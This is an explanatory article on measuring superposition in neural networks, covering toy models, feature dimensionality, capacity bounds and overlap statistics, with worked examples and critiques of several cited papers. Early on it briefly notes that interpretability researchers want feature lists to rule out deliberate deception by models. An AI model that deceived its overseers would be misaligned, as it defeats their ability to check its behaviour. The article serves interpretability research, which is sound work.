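# Measuring how much superposition a trained network uses

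## What is being measured: features, dimensions and superposition

An artificial neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer transforms a list of numbers and passes the new list to the next layer. The numbers in a layer's output are its activations, and their count, m, is its width. For any one input, the activations form a vector, a point in a space of m dimensions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute, look in that space for features, which are properties of the input that the layer represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this picture contains a dog".

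A layer is in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks trained on artificial data do this, and Elhage and colleagues suspected that large ones do too. If so, listing a model's neurons does not list its features. Elhage and colleagues wanted a list of features in order to rule out behaviours such as deliberate deception. They also conjectured that superposition makes networks easier to fool with small adversarial changes to the input. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues point out in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) that testing this conjecture on a real network requires a way to measure its superposition.

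### Features as directions

The usual starting assumption is the linear representation hypothesis. Suppose there are n features with values x₁ to xₙ on a given input. Each feature i has its own direction wᵢ in the activation space, and the layer's activation vector is the sum of those directions, each scaled by its feature's value:

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ

In matrix form this is h = Wx, where the columns of W are the feature directions. The features may be complicated functions of the input; only the step from feature values x to activations h has to be linear. The best-known example is in word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen".

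Researchers still dispute how far the assumption holds. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists many properties that researchers have found along single directions, including sentiment, truthfulness and the latitude of places. It also lists exceptions, such as language models arranging the days of the week in a circle and the numbers in two-digit sums on a spiral. The claim that every feature is a direction therefore looks false, though it is hard to refute the weaker claim that some are.

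The result depends heavily on which features one looks for. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on the board game Othello, where a linear readout correctly distinguished black pieces from white ones only 62 to 75% of the time. The same kind of readout reached 99% when used to distinguish "my" pieces from "yours".

A circle of weekdays can still fit the linear view. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of research notes, Chris Olah argues that the important properties are that features add together and that a feature's intensity scales its vector. A feature with those properties can have two or more dimensions, which makes features harder to count. The circle could be one two-dimensional feature, seven directions, or, if the points between Tuesday and Wednesday also mean something, a continuum. Any claim that a network has more features than dimensions depends on how we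 count such cases.

### Why sparsity makes extra features affordable

Two directions are orthogonal when their dot product is zero. If all the feature directions are orthogonal and of length one, the dot product of h with wᵢ is exactly xᵢ, because every other term vanishes. But mutually orthogonal directions are linearly independent, and a space of m dimensions holds at most m linearly independent directions. With more than m features, some directions must therefore overlap, and a readout along one of them picks up a false signal, called interference, from the features it overlaps with.

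The forum post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* notes that the number of directions whose pairwise overlaps all stay below a fixed tolerance can grow exponentially with the dimension m, and that directions toward random corners of a high-dimensional cube generally meet such a tolerance. Small overlaps still add up when many features are active together, so superposition helps only when features are sparse, meaning zero on most inputs.

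The smallest example of superposition has two features in one dimension. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work it out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* for features that are either on (1) or off (0), independently, each on with probability p. The first feature has direction +1 and the second has direction −1, so h = x₁ − x₂. ReLU(h) estimates the first feature and ReLU(−h) estimates the second, where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Both estimates are right when neither feature is on (h = 0), when only the first is on (h = 1), and when only the second is on (h = −1). The code fails only when both features are on, because they cancel, making h and both estimates 0.

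That failure has probability p² and adds one unit of squared error for each feature, so the expected total error is 2p². If the dimension instead represents only the first feature, and the second is always reconstructed as zero, the expected error is p. For features that are on 5% of the time, the expected error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 without. Sharing gives the lower error when the features are rare enough, which here means p below one half. If the second feature is reconstructed as its average value instead of zero, the error without sharing falls to p(1 − p) and the threshold drops to one third.

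### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues asked whether training would find such arrangements unaided. Their toy model squeezes n artificial features through a layer of m dimensions and tries to rebuild them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Wᵀ, the transpose of W, reads each feature back along the direction that stored it, and b is a vector of learned offsets. A negative offset lets the ReLU set small positive interference to zero. Each input feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the weighted squared error Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², averaged over inputs, where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

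In one run the model had five dimensions and 20 features, with the importance of feature i falling off as 0.7^i. A version without the ReLU gave each of the five most important features its own orthogonal direction and dropped the rest, whatever the sparsity. The ReLU version did the same on dense inputs. As the inputs grew sparser, it began to store more features, at first in opposite pairs like the one above and then in more elaborate arrangements. This result shows that training can produce superposition, but not how much of it a language model uses, because the features were synthetic and the experimenters chose their sparsity. Elhage and colleagues were unsure how much of the result would carry over to real networks.

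The matrix WᵀW, which appears in the model's second equation, is also the natural record of what the model has done. It has one row and one column per feature. The diagonal entry for feature i is the squared length of wᵢ, near 1 if the model represents the feature and near 0 if it does not. The entry in row i and column j is the dot product of wᵢ and wⱼ, their overlap. For three features in a plane, with unit directions 120 degrees apart, it looks like this:

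| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1 | −½ | −½ |
| Feature 2 | −½ | 1 | −½ |
| Feature 3 | −½ | −½ | 1 |

Suppose only feature 1 is on, with value t. The three readouts are t, −t/2 and −t/2 before the ReLU and t, 0 and 0 after it, which matches the input exactly. If all three features are on with the same value, every readout is t − t/2 − t/2 = 0, and the layer's state is the same as when no feature is on. The table of overlaps is identical in both cases, so the error they cause depends on which features occur together.

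Overlap between feature directions can even help a network. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a model of the same form as the standard toy model to record which of 10,000 common words occur in passages of Wikipedia text. Words that tend to occur together ended up with overlapping directions, so that "December" contributed to the reconstruction of "Christmas". The standard toy model cannot show this effect because its features are independent. A measure that treats all overlap as damage will misjudge a network that benefits from it.

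### Mixed neurons without superposition

Interest in superposition grew out of the puzzle of polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Superposition would explain such neurons, because if there are more features than neurons (n > m) and every feature appears in at least one neuron, some neuron must respond to more than one feature. But polysemantic neurons don't imply superposition, because rotating the feature directions away from the neuron axes can also produce them, even when there are no more features than neurons.

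In a layer with two neurons and two features, each feature can have its own neuron, so that w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1). Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives roughly (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The first neuron's activation is now 0.71(x₁ − x₂) and the second's is 0.71(x₁ + x₂), so both neurons respond to both features. Yet the dot product of the two directions is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, as before, so they don't overlap, and rotating back recovers each feature perfectly. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, calls this a trivial sense in which a code can be distributed. A score based on how mixed the neurons are would be zero for the first version and near its maximum for the second, although both carry the same information in the same geometry.

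Rotation is not the only way a neuron can come to respond to several features without superposition. Bricken and colleagues consider a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next word. If the neuron fires for one feature only, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours a neuron that fires for two features. But later layers cannot recover from its activation which of the two is present, so the neuron represents one ambiguous property rather than two separate features.

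### When nobody knows the directions

In the toy model one can read off W directly. In a trained network there are only activations, and the standard tool for estimating directions from them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It approximates each activation vector as h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, where the dᵢ are a large learned dictionary of directions, or latents, and the zᵢ measure how strongly each is active. An encoder with a ReLU computes the zᵢ from h. Training penalises the squared reconstruction error and the sum of the zᵢ, so the SAE learns to reconstruct each vector from few active latents. Training requires only activations, not labels. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons. They chose the dictionary size themselves, and trained versions with 512 to 131,072 latents on that same layer. The latents may not be the network's features. On synthetic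 data with known features, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found that three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features while accounting for about 71% of the variance in the data.

### Four questions and what a good measure would need

"How much superposition does this layer use?" can mean several things. The simplest is the number of features per dimension. In a real model, this ratio may be far higher than the features found so far suggest. Olah, writing for Anthropic, observed that an SAE with 13 million features had some for San Francisco neighbourhoods, but that the company's model Claude also knew the city's small coffee shops, which suggested that the model had at least a hundred times as many features.

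"How much superposition" can also mean how much the feature directions overlap, which the number of features and dimensions does not determine. For example, four features can fit into three dimensions in at least two ways, both with a ratio n/m of 4/3. They can form a regular tetrahedron, in which every pair has an overlap of −⅓, or one opposite pair plus two features with a dimension each, in which the opposite pair has an overlap of −1 and all other overlaps are zero.

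Another possible measure is how many features a later layer could recover. This depends on that layer and the data as well as on the feature directions. For example, recovering two features stored in opposite directions along one dimension requires a ReLU, and the two must rarely be active together. A final measure is how evenly the layer's activity is spread over its features. If one feature in that pair is active a thousand times as often as the other, the layer still stores two features, but nearly all of its activity belongs to one, so an effective number of features computed from their shares of the activity would be close to 1.

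Any measure of superposition should ideally work without a list of the true features, since nobody has one outside toy models. It should also ignore changes that make no difference to the network. For example, rotating all the feature directions together doesn't change WᵀW, and doubling every activation while halving the next layer's weights doesn't change the network's output. Bereska and colleagues criticize an early measure based on the size of the weights because this kind of rescaling can change its value arbitrarily.

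There is a harder version of this test. Double only the first neuron in the rotated example above, and halve the weights that read from it. The network computes the same function, but the cosine between the two feature directions goes from 0 to −0.6. No measure of angles can be indifferent to that, whereas a plain count of features is. (With more features than dimensions, no such stretching can remove every overlap.)

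A measure stated per dimension should also be able to exceed 1 when n exceeds m. This requirement rules out counting the non-zero eigenvalues of the activation covariance matrix, because a layer with m activations has at most m of them, however many features it holds. Bereska and colleagues encountered this limit when they tried to use eigenvalues to correct their own count.

Last, the numbers should be comparable between layers and between models. For estimates made with an SAE, this is the hardest requirement to meet, because the count depends on the dictionary size and the strength of the sparsity penalty. Bereska and colleagues therefore advise against reading their values as literal feature counts, and defend only comparisons between networks analysed with identical settings.

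## Features per dimension and feature dimensionality when the features are known

In a toy model, the experimenter chooses the features and can read their directions from the matrix W. Measuring superposition then starts with counting how many of the n features the model represents.

The squared length of wᵢ is the factor that multiplies xᵢ in its own readout. It is near 1 for a feature that the model represents and near 0 for one that it does not represent.

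### Counting features by length

Trained toy models do sort their features this way. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that, in models with 1,000 features, the lengths pile up around 0 and around 1 with little in between, across many widths and data distributions. Adding up the squared lengths therefore gives a rough count of the represented features:

‖W‖²_F = ‖w₁‖² + ‖w₂‖² + … + ‖wₙ‖²

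This is the squared Frobenius norm of W, the sum of the squares of all its entries. Elhage and colleagues used it in an experiment with n = 400 equally important, equally sparse features and m = 30 dimensions. They plotted the "dimensions per feature",

D* = m / ‖W‖²_F

against sparsity, and the curve had flat stretches at 1 and at ½. At D* = 1 the squared norm is 30, so the model has about one feature for each dimension. At D* = ½ it is 60, and when Elhage and colleagues looked at the vectors they found opposite pairs, two features to a dimension. The pairs persisted over a wide range of sparsity. Doubling m simply doubled the number of features learned, and n hardly mattered as long as it was much larger than m.

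The count works only while the lengths stay near 1, and little outside this toy model keeps them near 1. The harmless rescaling from the previous section, which doubles W and halves the next layer's weights, quadruples ‖W‖²_F. Bereska and colleagues used the inverse of D* as a baseline because they had no other weight-based measure, but they noted that Elhage and colleagues had meant it only for features of equal importance.

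Feature vectors can also have lengths other than 1 in the toy model. When five features form a pentagon, the model lengthens their vectors to compensate for its negative offset. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026), an audit of sparse autoencoders that begins by retraining the toy model, reports a larger deviation. With 160 features in 20 dimensions, each zero on 99% of inputs, the average squared length was about 1.40. The Frobenius count for that model is therefore about 160 × 1.40 = 224, which exceeds the actual number of features by 64.

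*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) still uses this measure. It defines the degree of superposition as the squared Frobenius norm per dimension, which is the reciprocal of D*, and the model's "representational power" as the squared norm itself. At a fixed width, the two differ only by a constant factor. A training method that only shortened every vector would lower both, so a fall in the degree of superposition needs a separate check on how many features the model dropped. The paper includes this check, treating a feature as dropped when its vector is shorter than 0.01.

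Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, use a count without the scale problem, in order to follow how many features a model represents as its width grows:

r = (Σᵢ ‖wᵢ‖²)² / Σᵢ ‖wᵢ‖⁴

If k vectors have the same length and the rest are zero, r = k. For example, if three features have squared lengths 1, 1 and 0, the Frobenius count is 2 and r = 2²/(1 + 1) = 2. Doubling W changes the squared lengths to 4, 4 and 0. The Frobenius count rises to 8, but r = 8²/(16 + 16) is still 2.

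But r falls when the lengths are unequal. With squared lengths of 4, 1 and 1, it is 36/18 = 2, although the model represents three features. It also ignores the absolute lengths, which carry information in the toy model. When inputs are dense and features are equally important, the model can use its 30 dimensions to store 30 arbitrary mixtures of all 400 features rather than 30 particular features. Each feature then has a squared length of about 30/400 = 0.075, too small for a usable readout. The Frobenius count is 30, which fairly describes a layer without superposition, but r is 400 if all the lengths are equal.

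Neither count depends on the directions of the feature vectors. Ten unit vectors pointing the same way would give 10 on both counts, though no decoder could tell the ten features apart.

### How much of a dimension each feature has

To bring directions in, Elhage and colleagues asked what fraction of a dimension each feature has to itself. They defined the dimensionality of feature i as

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²

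where ŵᵢ is wᵢ rescaled to length one and the sum runs over all n features. The term for j = i is ‖wᵢ‖², so the denominator equals the numerator plus the squared projections of all the other features onto feature i's direction. If those projections are zero, Dᵢ = 1. The more the other features project onto ŵᵢ, the closer Dᵢ gets to 0, and a feature with no vector at all gets 0 by convention.

For unit vectors in regular arrangements the sums are short:

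| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Denominator | Dᵢ | Sum of the Dᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature with its own dimension | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | ½ | 1 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 1 + ¼ + ¼ = 3/2 | ⅔ | 2 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 1 + 3 × 1/9 = 4/3 | ¾ | 3 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 1 + 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655 = 5/2 | ⅖ | 2 |

In the experiment with 400 features, the individual values clustered at these fractions and also at ⅜, which corresponds to a square antiprism (eight features in three dimensions). D* had plateaus only at 1 and ½. The per-feature values show that a model between those plateaus mixes several small arrangements.

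The dimensionalities of individual features also show groupings that an average hides. For five features in three dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found values of ⅔ and ½ occurring together, because three features form a triangle in one plane and the other two form an opposite pair along the remaining axis. The average is ⅗, the same as if each feature had ⅗ of a dimension. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this arrangement with "rock", "paper" and "scissors" in the plane and "heads" and "tails" on the axis.

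### Capacity and what it means for a readout

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, work with a quantity they call the capacity of feature i:

Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

Cᵢ equals the feature dimensionality Dᵢ. Multiplying the numerator and denominator of Dᵢ by ‖wᵢ‖² makes the numerator ‖wᵢ‖⁴. Since ‖wᵢ‖ŵᵢ = wᵢ, each term of the denominator becomes (wᵢ·wⱼ)², which gives Cᵢ. This form makes it easy to see that rotating W, or multiplying it by a nonzero constant, leaves the value unchanged.

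Scherlis and colleagues also interpret the ratio statistically. Suppose the features are uncorrelated and each has mean 0 and variance 1. The plain readout of feature i is wᵢ·h = Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ. Its covariance with xᵢ is ‖wᵢ‖² and its variance is Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)², so the squared correlation between readout and feature equals Cᵢ. Equivalently, Dᵢ is the share of the activations' variance along feature i's direction that comes from feature i.

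A value of ½ for an opposite pair thus means that a linear readout explains half of each feature's variance. A ReLU can still recover both features almost perfectly when they are rare, as the earlier example of two features in one dimension showed. The formula doesn't include sparsity, so Dᵢ is the same for a pair that almost never collides and a pair that collides on half of all inputs. Shi and colleagues accordingly call capacity a geometric statistic of the encoder that doesn't determine a decoder or an accuracy.

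The assumption of equal variances also matters, because rescaling a single column of W changes Dᵢ, although rescaling all of W does not. If one member of an opposite pair has length 2 and the other length 1, their dimensionalities are 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8 and 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. Measuring a feature in units twice as large has this effect, since its values halve and its vector must double in length to produce the same activations. The experimenter fixes the units in a toy model, but anyone computing Dᵢ elsewhere has to choose them. Scaling every feature to variance 1 preserves the statistical meaning of Dᵢ.

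### Why the values add up to at most m

In every row of the table, the values sum to the number of dimensions. Scherlis and colleagues proved that they can never sum to more. A short version of the argument, which Ivanov and colleagues give, uses the m × m matrix K = WWᵀ = Σⱼ wⱼwⱼᵀ. Suppose the feature vectors span all m dimensions, so that K has an inverse. The denominator of Cᵢ is wᵢᵀKwᵢ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, applied to the vectors K^½wᵢ and K^(−½)wᵢ, gives

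‖wᵢ‖⁴ ≤ (wᵢᵀKwᵢ)(wᵢᵀK⁻¹wᵢ)

and dividing by wᵢᵀKwᵢ gives Dᵢ ≤ wᵢᵀK⁻¹wᵢ. Summing the right-hand side over all features gives the trace of K⁻¹K, which is the trace of the m × m identity matrix:

Σᵢ Dᵢ ≤ Σᵢ wᵢᵀK⁻¹wᵢ = m

If the vectors span fewer than m dimensions, a pseudo-inverse replaces the inverse and the limit is the number of dimensions they do span.

The sum reaches m when the features fall into groups that occupy mutually orthogonal subspaces and each group spreads evenly over its own subspace. The triangle with an opposite pair, for example, gives 3 × ⅔ + 2 × ½ = 3. Scherlis and colleagues also showed that for any list of values between 0 and 1 that sums to m, some W achieves those values.

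Capacity is therefore a limited quantity that training divides among features. In a toy model with quadratic activations, the optimal allocation equalizes the marginal gain from capacity across features, except that very important features get a full dimension and very unimportant ones get nothing. Features in between share dimensions if they are sparse enough. If all n features are equally important, each gets m/n of a dimension, where m is the number of dimensions. In the ReLU model of Elhage and colleagues, by contrast, features stay near ½ under a wide range of conditions.

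Scherlis and colleagues propose the quantity wᵢᵀK⁻¹wᵢ from the proof as an alternative definition of capacity. For uncorrelated features of variance 1, it is the share of xᵢ's variance that the best linear readout explains. Dᵢ is the share explained by the linear readout along wᵢ, so it can't be larger than wᵢᵀK⁻¹wᵢ.

Unlike Dᵢ, the alternative also stays the same when the activation space is stretched, because the stretching cancels out of wᵢᵀK⁻¹wᵢ. In the earlier rotated example, doubling the first neuron, with the next layer compensating, lowers Dᵢ from 1 to 6.25/8.5, about 0.74, for both features, while the alternative stays at 1. However, the alternative can jump when W changes slightly, and Scherlis and colleagues left open which version would be more useful in realistic models.

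### The sum hides the number of features, the average can show it

The total feature dimensionality, Σᵢ Dᵢ, doesn't measure how much superposition a network uses. Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 toy models with 1,024 features each, at widths m from 16 to 512 and sparsities from 0 to 0.99, and the total was close to m throughout. It therefore gives only the width of the layer, which the experimenter already knows. For example, the total is 30 both for thirty features with a dimension each and for sixty features in opposite pairs, although only the second arrangement uses superposition.

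The average dimensionality over the represented features is 1 in one arrangement and ½ in the other. Averaging over all 400 features in the experiment of Elhage and colleagues would remove this difference, because the dropped features contribute zeros and both arrangements give 30/400 = 0.075.

For larger sets, two reference cases are useful. One is a set of unit vectors spread as evenly as possible, for which WWᵀ is a multiple of the identity matrix. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, use the standard mathematical name for this, a tight frame. The trace of WWᵀ is n, so the multiple must be n/m. Every denominator is then n/m, and

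Dᵢ = m/n

The other case is random directions. Two random unit vectors in m dimensions have an average squared dot product of 1/m, so the denominator is about 1 + (n − 1)/m, and

Dᵢ ≈ m/(m + n − 1)

With m = 100 and n = 1,000, the average feature dimensionality is 0.100 for the even set and 100/1,099 = 0.091 for the random set, and the totals are 100 and 91. At ten features per dimension, the average is therefore only slightly higher for a careful arrangement than for a random one. Dividing m by the average also estimates n fairly well, giving exactly 1,000 for the even set and 1,099 for the random one.

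With fewer features the estimate is much worse, because for random directions it overshoots by m − 1 whatever n is. For 100 random directions in 100 dimensions, the average is about 0.50 and the estimate is 199 features. An average of ½ can therefore mean that there are twice as many features as dimensions, or only as many features as dimensions but, unlike in the first case, badly arranged. Bal found such a case with 20 features in 20 dimensions, where every feature could have had its own dimension. At 99% sparsity, about 82% of the features seemed to share dimensions after 1,500 training steps, but none did after 8,000. Features this rare appear in few training batches, and the model had not finished separating them by step 1,500.

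Estimating n from an average over all n features is circular, since anyone with the full list can count it. Using a sample avoids this problem. If the features are uncorrelated with variance 1, K is the covariance matrix of the activations, and Dᵢ is ‖wᵢ‖² divided by the variance of the activations along ŵᵢ. We can then compute Dᵢ for one known feature without knowing the others, and the average over a representative sample of represented features would estimate m/n. However, features in real data are correlated, and the ones researchers know are unlikely to be representative.

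### A reported blind spot

Bal describes a flaw in feature dimensionality that would be serious if it were real: a feature whose vector has negligible length can get the maximum score of 1. Bal's example has three features in two dimensions, with w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0, 1) and w₃ = (10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁶). The model barely represents the third feature, yet Bal reports D₃ = 1.

The formula printed in the audit, ‖wᵢ‖²/Σⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)², lacks the hat on wᵢ in the denominator, so it doesn't rescale wᵢ to length one. For the third feature, the numerator is 2 × 10⁻¹² and the denominator is 10⁻¹² + 10⁻¹² + 4 × 10⁻²⁴, so the ratio is indeed 1 to eleven decimal places. In the original formula, the denominator uses ŵ₃ = (0.71, 0.71) and is ½ + ½ plus a negligible term. This gives D₃ ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹², which is correct for a feature that has effectively vanished.

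The blind spot therefore comes from the misprinted formula, which gives Dᵢ/‖wᵢ‖² instead of Dᵢ. The code seems to contain the same error, since Bal says that a unit test enforces the value of 1. The two formulas agree for vectors of length one, so Bal's other checks, on orthonormal features and on an opposite pair, gave the right results.

The error affects one of the audit's findings. In the model with 160 features in 20 dimensions, Bal reports a dimensionality of about 0.08 for every feature. That is below the audit's cut-off of 0.1 for features that may not be represented, even though the feature vectors are long. Bal concludes that this is a third regime, "diffuse sharing", outside the usual division into dedicated, shared and dropped features. Correcting the error by multiplying by the average squared length, 1.40, raises 0.08 to about 0.11. An even spread would give 20/160 = 0.125,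 and random directions would give 20/179 = 0.112. The model looks like an ordinary case of heavy superposition, with features pointing in roughly random directions.

Bal's advice to check the lengths alongside the dimensionalities still holds after the correction. Dᵢ ignores the overall scale, so it can't distinguish 400 evenly spread unit vectors from the dense-input model above, whose 400 vectors are all too short for a usable readout. Both have an average of 0.075. A single tiny vector can also score 1 if it lies along a dimension that no other feature uses. For example, if w₃ = (0, 0, 10⁻⁶) and the other two features are unit vectors on the other axes, the original formula gives D₃ = 1. Scherlis and colleagues note that capacity goes to 0 as a vector shrinks to zero along almost any direction, and this case is the exception. It can't arise when the other features span the space. A fixed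 cut-off such as 0.1 is also a poor test of whether a model represents a feature, because the average must fall below 0.1 when there are more than ten features per dimension.

### Many small features, and data points as features

Many feature vectors that are individually negligible may together lower the measured dimensionality of other features. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained toy models with 10,000 features and only two dimensions. Given enough data, the models arranged five features in a pentagon and largely ignored the other 9,995. Each of the five should have had a dimensionality of ⅖, but the measured values were notably lower. Henighan and colleagues believe this is because the small contributions of the ignored features add up in the denominator.

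A simple example shows why this is plausible. Suppose the pentagon's vectors have length 1 and the other 10,000 have length 0.01, spread evenly around the plane. Each of the others adds an average of 0.0001/2 to the denominator, so together they raise it from 2.5 to 3. The dimensionality of each pentagon feature then drops from 0.40 to 0.33. The other features share the remaining third of a dimension, with about 0.00003 each.

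With little training data, the same models did something else. Henighan and colleagues applied the formula to training examples, replacing each feature vector by the activation vector hᵢ that example i produces:

D(example i) = ‖hᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ĥᵢ·hⱼ)²

Models trained on a small number of examples, T, memorised them. The activation vectors for the examples formed a regular polygon with T corners, and each example had a dimensionality of 2/T, as expected if the examples share two dimensions equally. In the same models, the feature vectors formed no recognisable pattern and the feature dimensionalities were small.

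*Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks* (2025) applied both versions to a feed-forward network with four layers of 2,000 neurons, trained on either 100 or 20,000 examples. Feature dimensionality did not correlate strongly with how well the network generalised. The paper treats it as a measure of superposition but not of feature quality, because in general nobody knows which input features are relevant.

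## How much feature directions overlap: interference statistics

The overlaps between feature directions are the off-diagonal entries of WᵀW. A model with 400 features has 79,800 pairs of directions, so comparing models requires summarizing their overlaps. The common summaries are either a sum of the overlaps or the largest overlap, and the same models can rank differently depending on which is used.

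### Adding up the overlaps

For each feature in the toy model, Elhage and colleagues computed

sᵢ = Σⱼ≠ᵢ (ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²

which is the other features' contribution to the denominator of feature dimensionality. It is 0 if feature i is orthogonal to all the others. Elhage and colleagues read a value of 1 or more as a sign that some group of other features can activate feature i's direction as strongly as feature i itself.

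To see why, suppose each of the other features has a value proportional to its overlap with ŵᵢ, scaled so that the squared values sum to 1. The readout along ŵᵢ is then √sᵢ, compared with 1 for feature i alone when its value and vector length are both 1. This requires negative values for features with negative overlap, but the toy model's features are never negative. For example, in an opposite pair sᵢ is 1, yet the other feature can only lower the readout.

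If all the directions have length one, adding up the sᵢ gives the total squared overlap

T = Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

which counts every pair twice. Shi and colleagues show that T has a lower limit when n exceeds m. The matrix WᵀW has n ones on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues sum to n. At most m of them are nonzero, because W has only m rows. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squares of m numbers that sum to n must sum to at least n²/m. The sum of the squared eigenvalues is also the sum of all the squared entries of WᵀW, and n of that comes from the diagonal. Subtracting it gives

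T ≥ n²/m − n = n(n − m)/m

For five directions in a plane, the limit is 5 × 3/2 = 7.5. In a regular pentagon, each direction has an overlap of 0.309 with each of its two neighbours and −0.809 with each of the other two. The squared overlaps sum to 1.5 per direction, or 7.5 for all five, so the pentagon reaches the limit. Any tight frame also reaches it, because its nonzero eigenvalues are all equal.

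The limit works out to n/m − 1 per feature, and random directions average (n − 1)/m. T is therefore a poor measure of how well the features are arranged when n is much larger than m, as is the average feature dimensionality. T can also be large when the features don't outnumber the dimensions. Ten copies of one direction have a T of 90, whether the layer has five dimensions or 5,000.

### The largest overlap

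The coherence of a set of unit directions is its largest overlap, ignoring sign:

μ = maxᵢ≠ⱼ |wᵢ·wⱼ|

The limit on T also gives a limit on μ. Dividing n(n − m)/m by the n(n − 1) terms in the sum gives the smallest possible average squared overlap, and the largest squared overlap can't be below the average. Hence

μ ≥ √((n − m)/(m(n − 1)))

The Welch bound is a lower limit on the coherence of n directions in m dimensions, which is the largest overlap between any two of them. It approaches 1/√m as n grows. Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that a set reaches the bound only if it is a tight frame in which every pair overlaps by the same amount, as in the triangle (½) and the tetrahedron (⅓). Many combinations of n and m allow no such set. For five directions in a plane, the bound is 0.61, but the pentagon's coherence is 0.81. No five directions do better, because among five lines through a point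 in a plane, two must be within 36 degrees of each other.

A single bad pair fixes the coherence of a set of any size. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark that tests sparse autoencoders on synthetic data with known features, use a less fragile statistic. They find each feature's largest absolute cosine with any other feature and average the results:

ρ = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ≠ᵢ |ŵᵢ·ŵⱼ|

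The following sets all have four unit directions in a plane, and so two features per dimension:

| Arrangement | Total squared overlap T | Coherence μ | Mean largest cosine ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two opposite pairs, at right angles | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Two directions at right angles, each used twice | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Directions at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees | 4 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| One direction used three times, one at right angles to it | 6 | 1 | 0.75 |

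All the arrangements have the same number of features, but each statistic varies across them. The last arrangement even looks better than the first by mean largest cosine, because one of its four features overlaps with nothing. The first two rows have the same value for every statistic because none of the three depends on the sign of the overlap. But a ReLU readout can separate rare features that point in opposite directions, and it can't separate features that point in the same direction.

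### Why ten trillion directions can overlap less than 100,000

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso derive the exact distribution of the largest cosine for random directions. Its mean is about 0.163 for 100,000 directions in 768 dimensions, the width of the small language model GPT-2, and about 0.083 for 10 trillion directions in 8,192 dimensions. The second case has about half the overlap of the first, even though it has over a billion features per dimension and the first has about 130, so a low mean largest cosine is not evidence that a network uses little superposition.

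The explanation lies in how random directions behave in high-dimensional spaces. The dot product of two random unit vectors is a sum of m terms, each around 1/m in size and equally likely to be positive or negative. Such terms mostly cancel, leaving a typical total of 1/√m, which is 0.036 in 768 dimensions and 0.011 in 8,192. Large overlaps are extremely rare, since the share of directions whose cosine with a given one exceeds x falls roughly as e^(−mx²/2). Among n directions, the largest cosine is therefore around

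√(2 ln n / m)

Going from 100,000 directions to 10 trillion multiplies ln n by only 2.6, while going from 768 dimensions to 8,192 multiplies m by 10.7. (The approximation printed in *SynthSAEBench*, √(ln n/m), lacks the 2. For the benchmark's own 16,384 features in 768 dimensions it would give 0.11, whereas the exact formula gives 0.15.)

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso overstate the case when they add that optimal placement would achieve essentially the same value as random placement whenever n is far below 2^m. Take the 1,024 coordinate axes of a 1,024-dimensional space and add 1,024 mutually orthogonal directions whose coordinates are all ±1/32. Every overlap is then 0 or ±1/32, so the mean largest cosine is 0.031, compared with about 0.11 for 2,048 random directions. A trained network could thus do considerably better than random, at least when it doesn't have vastly more features than dimensions.

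Interference on a readout depends more on the number of active features, k, than on the number stored, n. With random directions in m dimensions, the k overlaps partly cancel, and *The Ball and the Box* (2026) gives the interference on any one readout as of order √(k/m). With 40 active features of value 1, that is 0.23 in 768 dimensions and 0.07 in 8,192, however many inactive features the layer stores.

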